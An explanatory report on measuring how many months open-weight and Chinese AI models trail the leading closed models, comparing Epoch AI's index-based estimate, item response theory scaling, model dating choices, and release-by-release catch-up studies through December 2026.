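# How far leading AI developers are ahead of their followers

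## What it means for one AI developer to be months behind another

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a larger group is behind them by a gap that analysts usually measure in months. The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached by a given date, and the released frontier counts only publicly available models. A follower is any developer whose best model is below the frontier. The number of months a follower is behind depends on which tests analysts use, how they define lag, and the date from which they count a model as existing, so published figures for the same two developers can differ by a factor of several.

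### The developers

Three US companies lead in December 2026. Anthropic's best public model is Claude Fable 5.2. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the company opened it to all paying users in November and kept Mythos 5.2, a version of the model without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. OpenAI has GPT-6.2 Astra and Google has Gemini 4 Neon.

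Which developer's model ranks first depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first on 3 December, using a long-run capability scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched in October. A week earlier, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks covering eleven fields from chip design to law. They also called it bad at software engineering.

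Membership of the leading group changes quickly too. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that in early September Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind a new model from Meta. Willison describes a slide from the Gemini 4 launch that gives Neon 61 points on the same index. In late October, 58 points had been enough for first place. Meta, Amazon and SpaceX are the main US companies further back.

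The other large group of followers publishes its models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's own service or selected partners. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

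Four Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models: Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Moonshot is well ahead of the rest. In the October ranking by Artificial Analysis, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, compared with 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each scored 32, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Alibaba had previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 in July and promised to publish its weights.

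The lag of open models behind closed ones is a different measure from the lag of China behind the United States, because some American models are open-weight and some Chinese models are not. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through a service. Kimi K3.1 Pro is nevertheless often used to represent the follower in both comparisons.

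### Why the size of the gap matters

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, cares about the gap because it "changes who controls the future". The argument starts from a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. The analyst estimates that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. At that rate, a follower four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's, and one a year behind can handle tasks an eighth as long.

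If several developers stay within a few months of each other, the field is multipolar, meaning that several companies or states have comparable AI capability and can soon match whatever one of them achieves. A long or growing lag could let a single developer dominate. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. We can't judge how close a developer is to such an advantage from the number of months alone, because the same lag means a larger gap when progress is faster. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a four-month lag would go from a factor of two to a factor of sixteen.

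The open-weight lag also matters because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it and withdraw it. Özcan and colleagues note that users can remove a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). The lag is therefore roughly how long governments and security teams have between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its arrival in a form that no one controls.

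People disagree about whether a short gap is good. Two parties with an obvious stake in the answer take opposite sides. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes the closed approach as an oligopoly in which a few companies and nations monopolize the benefits of AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", in a post quoted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

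### Three measures of one gap

On a graph of capability over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between leader and follower on the same date. The two lags are horizontal distances. The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a leader releases a model scoring 100 on 1 January, then models scoring 110 on 1 May, 120 on 1 September and 130 on the next 1 January. On that last day, a follower releases its only model, which scores 115. The follower then improves by 1.5 points a month.

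| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 130 − 115 | 15 points |
| Backward-looking lag, nearest model above | 1 September to 1 January | 4 months |
| Backward-looking lag, nearest model below | 1 May to 1 January | 8 months |
| Backward-looking lag, trend line | 1 July to 1 January | 6 months |
| Forward-looking lag | 15 ÷ 1.5 | 10 months |

The backward-looking lag takes up three rows because the leader never released a model that scored exactly 115. Counting from the leader's first model at or above the follower's score gives a minimum, since the leader had passed 115 by September. Counting from the leader's last model below that score gives a maximum. The lag can also be counted from the start of July, when a line drawn through the leader's releases, rising 2.5 points a month, crosses 115.

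scaling01 prefers fitted lines, one for each side where the record is long enough, because they also show whether the gap is shrinking or growing. The price is that the answer depends on the type of curve, and that a line smooths over a sudden jump. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the trend-line lag came out longer than both the minimum and the maximum, and scaling01 concedes that the method may put that model at a disadvantage.

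Raschka compares a follower's model with the nearest model above it in score, as does yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. This method doesn't require fitting a curve, but the result depends on the date of measurement. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, a closed model had reached its score 64 days before. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so measuring it at release makes followers look closer to the leaders than measuring it on an ordinary date.

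The forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends mostly on how fast the follower is assumed to improve. If the follower in the example improved by 2.5 points a month, as the leader did, it would need six months to catch up, the same as the backward-looking trend-line lag. At 1.5 points a month, it would need ten. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did, and shorter if it improves faster. By the time the follower reaches the leader's current level, the leader will probably have improved further.

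A gap in points doesn't convert to a fixed number of months either. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, and by an average of 8 points on its own index. It compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Putting different tests on one scale

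A 15-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing what a point measures. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests behind its index in October 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, to 12 points behind, though neither model had changed. Lags based on the nearest model above or below are slightly more reliable because they depend only on the order of the models, not the distances between them, but new tests can change the order too.

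Raw percentages also mislead near the top of a test, where two quite different models may both get almost everything right. And models from different years have often taken different tests. Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, deals with both problems by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from one table of results. In its simplest form the probability of a correct answer is

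p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. p is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit below. For AI models, analysts usually treat a whole benchmark as a single question and p as the expected score.

Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and model B scores 27% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. Model C has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If we arbitrarily set the easy test's difficulty at 0, C's ability is 2, because σ(2) is about 0.88. C got half of the hard test right, so that test's difficulty equals C's ability, 2. A's ability is 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73, and B's is also 1, because σ(1 − 2) is about 0.27. A and B are therefore equally able, even though their scores differ by 46 percentage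 points.

The same formula explains why scores crowd together near the top of the scale. A model four units above a test's difficulty scores 98.2%, and a model five units above it scores 99.3%. That extra unit of ability adds only about one percentage point, compared with 23 in the middle of the scale.

Many versions add a slope α to each test, so that p = σ(α(θ − δ)). For a model one unit above the test's difficulty, a slope of 0.5 gives p = 62% and a slope of 2 gives 88%. A test with a steep slope separates models of similar ability sharply, but only near its own difficulty. Scores rise slowly over a wide range of ability when the slope is shallow, as on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits this version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's index uses the approach. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial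 Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies a closely related formula to 733 model versions.

All of this assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. They found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models showed the opposite pattern. In a more extreme case from Artificial Analysis's October results, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests, but scored only 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, against the leader's 63%.

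### Which date counts

Measuring a lag also requires choosing which date to use for each model. There are at least three options: when its developer finishes training it, when staff or chosen partners get limited access, as often happens, and when the public gets access. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to selected organisations first and was due to reach paying users within days. The wait between limited access and public release can be much longer.

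A follower's model can also be dated in more than one way. Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Schock (2026) reported in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. The 64-day lag that Raschka measured at the release of the weights would have been 52 days if counted from the presentation. The earlier date is probably better for judging how good Chinese developers are, but only the later one shows when anyone can download the capability.

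The choice of date can matter more on the leader's side. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April as part of its Glasswing project. Scaling01 adds that the employees' version may not have been identical to the launched one and that it is unclear when training ended. The public got a model of nearly the same estimated capability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The 105 days from 24 February to 9 June are longer than the entire lag that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

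## Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published with Epoch AI on 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical criterion for catching up. The same data would have given six months if they had required an open-weight model to outscore a closed one.

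### How the index works

Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top. The ECI covers longer periods by combining benchmarks, using the version of the item response formula above that includes slopes. By mid-2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its only input is benchmark results, not release date, developer or computing power, so nothing in the method favours newer or American models.

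Epoch rescales the raw numbers from the fit so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

How much an ECI point changes a model's score on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If two models are 8 ECI points apart, with one as far above that difficulty as the other is below it, the formula predicts scores of 58% and 42% on WeirdML, where the gap looks modest,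 and 70% and 30% on ARC-AGI.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon (the length of tasks it can handle), as measured by the AI evaluation group METR. If that still holds, a model 8 points behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long.

Real scores scatter around the formula's predictions. The current version of the index allows for this by giving each benchmark its own noise level s and assuming a standard deviation of

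2s√(p(1 − p))

around an expected score of p. The scatter is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because results near either end say little about ability.

A model's score can also change without the model being retested, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when it adds new results. In the data behind the May estimate, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. By 1 September, their scores were 161.71 and 151.00, and the gap between them had grown from 7.8 points to 10.7.

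### The calculation of May 2026

Edwards and Emberson repeated the following steps for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available on that day.
2. Compare it with the models that had held the overall record up to then.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
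4. Count the days since that date.

The headline lag is the average of the 148 results. It is backward-looking and includes days when followers had released nothing new and were falling further behind.

Step 3 requires a measure of how certain the scores are, which Epoch AI estimated with a bootstrap. They drew results at random from the full table of benchmark scores, putting each one back after drawing it, so some results appeared several times in the new table and others not at all. Then they refitted the index to the new table. Repeating this many times gave many slightly different scores for each model.

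Epoch AI compared the two models within each version. A random draw that leaves out a particular hard test may shift both scores in the same direction, and this pairing cancels the shared shift. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the versions, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

Under this rule, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's central score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. The score gap, which does not depend on such a rule, averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The daily gap in the published scores was smallest, at 6 points, just after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January. It reached 9.5 points in March and stayed there for several weeks.

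### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Kimi K2.6 became the best open-weight model on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.60. It outscored GPT-5 Pro (150.21), which OpenAI released on 7 October 2025 and which held the overall record until Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) on 18 November.

On a strict comparison, then, the frontier was last at or below Kimi K2.6's level on 17 November 2025, five months earlier. But Gemini 3 Pro was less than 2 points better, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely (148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro). Kimi K2.6 may well have won 5% of the paired comparisons. The lag on its release day depends on how far up the list of record holders it could still do that:

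| Latest record holder counted as matched | ECI score | Last day it held the record | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (strict rule) | 150.21 | 17 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 10 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 4 February 2026 | 2.5 months |

GPT-5.2 Pro scores less than a point above Gemini 3 Pro, but counting it as matched by Kimi K2.6 shortens the lag by almost two months. Such a match is unlikely, because the ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro no longer overlap in the September scores.

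The score gap to GPT-5.4 Pro that day was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. Four other closed models had held the record between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another strong open-weight model released that week, had too few results to be scored in May. Its omission probably made no difference to the estimate, because its September score of 149.24 is lower than Kimi K2.6's.

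### Why 8 points became four months

The score gap divided by the frontier's yearly rate of progress should roughly equal the lag. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set records from September 2024 onward, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

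At 14 points a year, the frontier takes 6.9 months to rise by 8 points, the headline score gap. The headline lag of four months is about three months shorter than that, and corresponds to a rise of only 4.7 points.

The 5% rule explains most of this difference, because it in effect counts an open-weight model as having caught up when it is still 2 or 3 points behind. Without the rule, the lag is six months. Rounding could account for much of the remaining difference, since a gap of 7.5 points, which rounds to 8, corresponds to 6.4 months.

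The rule finds the most recent frontier model that the open-weight model might plausibly have matched, given the noise in the data. Four months is therefore roughly the short end of the plausible range. Six or seven months is a better estimate of the typical lag in early 2026.

The rule also makes followers look closer when the data are noisier. If an open-weight model has few benchmark results and they are inconsistent, its score will vary more between bootstrap versions, so it will more easily beat stronger models in 5% of them. Better testing would then lengthen the measured lag even if every model stayed the same.

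The strict rule also has a drawback, because tiny differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 in May, 0.06 points below GPT-5, so the strict rule put it eight months behind. In the September data it scored 150.85, just above GPT-5 Pro, and the same rule puts it less than five months behind. Some tolerance for near-ties is therefore reasonable, but the tolerance Edwards and Emberson chose always favours the follower.

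A trend line avoids both problems, although it assumes steady progress. In the September data, the frontier's trend line reaches Kimi K2.6's score at the end of August 2025, 7.6 months before that model was released. This is longer than the strict lag because the record holders in autumn 2025 scored slightly below the line until Gemini 3 Pro came out.

### Comparison with earlier estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag at three months and the score gap at 7 points, for the period since January 2023. Comparing these figures with the May ones gives only weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. Edwards and Emberson call the newer gap only "slightly larger".

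Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which puts four months well within the interval. The interval for the score gap was 0 to 14 points.

The two studies also averaged differently, so they could give different answers even with identical data. For October, Emberson took each score level that both closed and open-weight models had reached, measured how long the open-weight models had needed to get there, and averaged over the levels. Levels that no open-weight model had reached yet didn't count. The May method averages over days, and on each day the wait for the next open-weight release counts in full.

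The lag has also varied widely around its long-run average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126, which is not a significant difference. A few months later the gap closed completely when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. It reopened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. A 7-point gap also represents less time than it used to. At the pace of non-reasoning models, the frontier took 14 months to advance 7 points, and at the pace since reasoning models appeared, it takes six.

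A 2024 report from Epoch, which predates the index, compared open and closed models one benchmark at a time and found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. It is now mainly useful as history, but the wide range shows how much the lag can vary around a single average.

### The lag between China and the United States

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to hold the ECI record since 2023 came from a US developer. Over that period, the best Chinese model was seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

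Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, yet the estimated lag is seven months for Chinese models and three or four for open-weight models. Different counting rules account for part of the difference. The China analysis counts a model as level if its score is within 1 point, a much smaller allowance than the 5% rule gives. It also averages over days, as the May study does, so it includes the waiting time that the October study left out. And it excludes Llama 3.1 405B, the American model that closed the open-weight gap in 2024.

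When that analysis appeared, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it in late January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release.

China's lag and the open-weight lag did separate slightly in May 2026. On 19 May, Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max as a service without publishing its weights. In the September data, the model scores 153.55, above every open-weight model of the time. On a strict comparison, China was 5.3 months behind the frontier that day and the best open-weight model was 6.0 months behind. The difference would grow if more Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

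### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

Few people can run the largest open-weight models on their own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, its weights take up roughly 500 gigabytes of memory, which requires a server with several expensive chips.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 estimate by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. The newer scores are roughly consistent with this. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, released on 2 April 2026, has 31 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at four bits each and so fit on a high-end gaming card. It scores 142.40 in the September data, almost the same as the 142.67 of OpenAI's o1, which held the record until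 the end of March 2025. The lag is almost exactly a year if we count that as a match, and more than 15 months if we don't. Compressing the model may also reduce its ability.

This longer lag applies to misuse by individuals with ordinary equipment. Companies, governments and criminal groups that can rent servers only have to wait for the open-weight release.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May figures may understate the gap, both concerning the benchmarks it relies on. One is that the index only includes models with enough public results, so it leaves out the highly capable models that leading companies sometimes hold back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The estimate therefore measures the lag behind the best released models.

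The other is that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, than on public ones. Developers of open-weight models may be optimising harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind WeirdML, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on the held-out ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The ECI combines both kinds.

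Some of that difference may be an artefact of the testing. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score. The WeirdML team also warns that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, one of the held-out tests, may have inflated the closed models' scores. But these problems would have to be large to remove a difference of about four months, and the team suspects that the lag on real work is even longer.

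One bias in October 2025 worked in the opposite direction. Several new open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had too few results for a score, so Epoch AI thought the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was.

### Scores since May

By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had published no newer estimate of the general open-weight lag, only estimates for particular skills. Aiden Ament and Greg Burnham found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, where the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. The estimated lag in cyber capability was six to seven months.

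The September scores allow two checks on the general estimate. Over the same 148 days, they give an average score gap of about 9 points instead of 8, mainly because GPT-5.5 Pro's fitted score is now higher. The new gap is still within the original interval of 7 to 11 and corresponds to about eight months of frontier progress.

The gap also depends a lot on the day it is measured. In mid-July, Claude Fable 5 led Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by more than 10 points, but it led Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, by only 5.

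## Catch-up times release by release, 2023 to 2026

Two studies from the second half of 2026 follow individual releases and show how long a particular closed model went unmatched, which Epoch AI's averages don't. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in August that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new period of AI development. Raschka's December series shows no such trend. The two methods can also give very different figures for the same model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 17 months to catch up by SemiAnalysis' method and was 71 days behind by Raschka's.

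### Three periods with their own tests

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that no single set of tests can cover the whole history, because each test separates good models from better ones only for a while. It therefore splits the history into early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agents (2025 onwards). An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors.

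Each period has its own tests. The early-scaling tests include school mathematics problems and programming problems that need only one function. The reasoning tests include competition mathematics and expert-level questions, and the four agent tests cover software engineering, web research and other office work. Within each period, Cloutier and colleagues set the best result to 100, scaled the other models' results to it and took an equal-weight average. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened the period.

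| Period | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The first figure assumes that the clock starts in March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

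The starting gaps shrank as well. Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo (39.9 against 75.7). In the reasoning period, DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind o1. The 8.5-month catch-up time includes the four months before R1 was released, so the 12.1-point gap lasted only another four.

### Does the catch-up time halve?

The catch-up time fell from 17 months to 8.5 and then to 4.8, close to halving each time. Cloutier and colleagues call the halving "remarkably consistent", but three periods give only two ratios, and the second depends on which closed model marks the start of the agent period. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the study's own tests. With GPT-5.2 as the model to match, the second drop is less than a third.

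The earlier starting points matter just as much. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 95.5 on the early-scaling tests, and DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 that December, which the study counts as a match. That catch-up took about seven months, less than the 8.5 months of the following period. For o1, the study starts counting from the September 2024 preview, but OpenAI released the finished model in December. If R1-0528 also matched the finished model, it did so in under six months, and the improvement from the reasoning period to the agent period nearly disappears.

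The trend also depends on which open-weight models the study tested. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so a weaker model that the study didn't test might have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. That would shorten the first catch-up time and flatten the trend.

Leading developers also release models far more often now. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average interval between frontier releases was 213 days in the first period, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4 releases, then 2.2, then 2.9 to 3.6. Followers now match a given model sooner, but by then the leaders have released at least as many newer ones as before. Followers may be catching up sooner partly because each new model is now a smaller step.

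Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that recent catch-up times look short because leaders now spend longer on safety testing before a release. They reply that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, a longer delay than the 114 days they assume for Claude Mythos and its public version, Fable 5. This shows that long delays aren't new, but it is weak evidence about the trend because none of their catch-up times is measured from GPT-4 or Fable 5.

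The most serious doubt concerns the tests, because developers can easily raise their scores on public ones by training on closely similar tasks, as Cloutier and colleagues concede. Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the machine-learning researcher Lambert (2026) expects Chinese developers to keep up wherever somebody can build a training environment that mirrors a test, but adds that it would be "incredibly naive" to attribute their success to this alone.

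Amazon (2026) published results with its Ergo model that show how much the choice of test can matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, more than any closed model in the comparison. DeepSWE is a public software test and one of the four that SemiAnalysis used for the agent period. On Amazon's private software engineering tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%.

If such tests overstated the ability of open-weight models equally in every period, the catch-up times would all be too short, but the halving could still be real. If developers have increasingly trained towards tests, that alone could have produced the halving. Stable model rankings don't show which is the case, because the trend can change even when the rankings don't. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, then removed the benchmarks suspected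 of having leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly moved (a correlation of 0.998), but the measured price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total decline of 0.73.

### The same history on one scale

For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had the same score or higher. This method needs no periods or starting models. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page defines as an item response theory estimate across all the company's tests. The index is therefore closely related to Epoch AI's.

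| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. SemiAnalysis and Raschka can both be right because they asked different questions. SemiAnalysis asked how long GPT-3.5 Turbo went unmatched, and Raschka asked how recently closed models had first reached the level of Llama 3.1 405B.

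DeepSeek-R1 is a more revealing case, because Raschka and SemiAnalysis both count from the release of the o1 preview. Raschka stops counting after 130 days, when R1 came out. SemiAnalysis counts for another four months, because R1 was still 12.1 points short. Raschka's figures are minimum lags, while SemiAnalysis's are the full time it took to match a particular leader.

Raschka's five figures show no downward trend. If the lag had halved with each period from Llama's 71 days, it would now be about 18 days. Ergo was not the best open-weight model when it appeared. Without it, a straight line through the other four figures falls by only eight days a year, while those figures differ by up to 66 days. The lag fell steadily across the three Chinese models, from 130 days to 95 to 64, but rose between the two American ones. With so few releases, a slow decline remains possible.

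Other series offer some evidence that the gap is narrowing, mostly in coding. In June 2026 yaroslavvb found that the lag on Artificial Analysis' older Intelligence Index had peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and had since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. The older part of that series is noisy because models from 2023 get almost nothing right on the hard 2026 tests used to score them.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) half-seriously extended the same index's trend and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures and found that the average lag was flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other measures. On 3 December, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

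Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a figure more favourable to followers, estimating from METR's data that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates the gap would close in about 11 months. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this fits Dborin's finding that coding is the exception.

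### Why the release-day lag is a low point

Release-day figures leave out the growth in the lag between releases. Suppose each new open-weight leader arrives 90 days behind and the next one follows 120 days later. The lag then grows from 90 days to 210 before it drops again, and averages 150 days, or five months. Release-day lags of about three months are therefore consistent with Epoch AI's reported four-month average over all days.

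On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November widened the score gap but did not increase Kimi's lag in days, which is counted from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's level. A new open-weight leader can shrink both gaps within a day. On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the best open-weight models at 44 points on its Intelligence Index, 16 behind Fable 5. A day later, yaroslavvb's data included Z.ai's new GLM-5.2, at 51.

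### How Artificial Analysis weights its tests

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, and it changes often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them introduced in September. That is why Raschka used the newer Progress Index for comparisons over time. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

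| Category | Test | Weight | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | yes |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | no |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | yes |
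| General | AA-Omniscience (facts and false claims) | 15% | yes |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | no |

In early September Mozilla wrote that open models had "caught up". The best of them was then three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap was still three points in October, until version 5 of the index widened it to 12. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% against 68% for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and on Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34% against 59%. After weighting, these two public tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. Artificial Analysis stresses that 60% of the new index is private, but the private tests therefore explain less of the change than one might expect. Both public tests are hard and new to the index, so developers may have had little time to train for them.

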